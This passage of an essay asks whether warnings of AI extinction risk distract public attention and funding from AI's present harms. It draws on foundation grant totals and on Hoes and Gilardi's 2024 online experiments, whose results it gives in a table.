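Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has been unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention, and that government strategies for AI very often include long sections on it. In November 2023, a few months after the height of the public argument about extinction, ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms. By then, Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million in total to reduce extreme risks from AI. Both sums are far larger than anything available in 2016, which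 again suggests that funding for both causes grew.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on public opinion directly. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

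Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

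| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

The significance levels allow for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the drop in perceived impact supports the distraction argument, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

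These results count against the idea that alarming headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants saw the headlines only once, and the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of risk high ratings, while a foundation that gives more money to one has less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not grants, and the grants that mattered most in AI safety came from a few donors who had reached their own conclusions. A closer test would have grantmakers divide a fixed budget after reading one set of headlines or the other.
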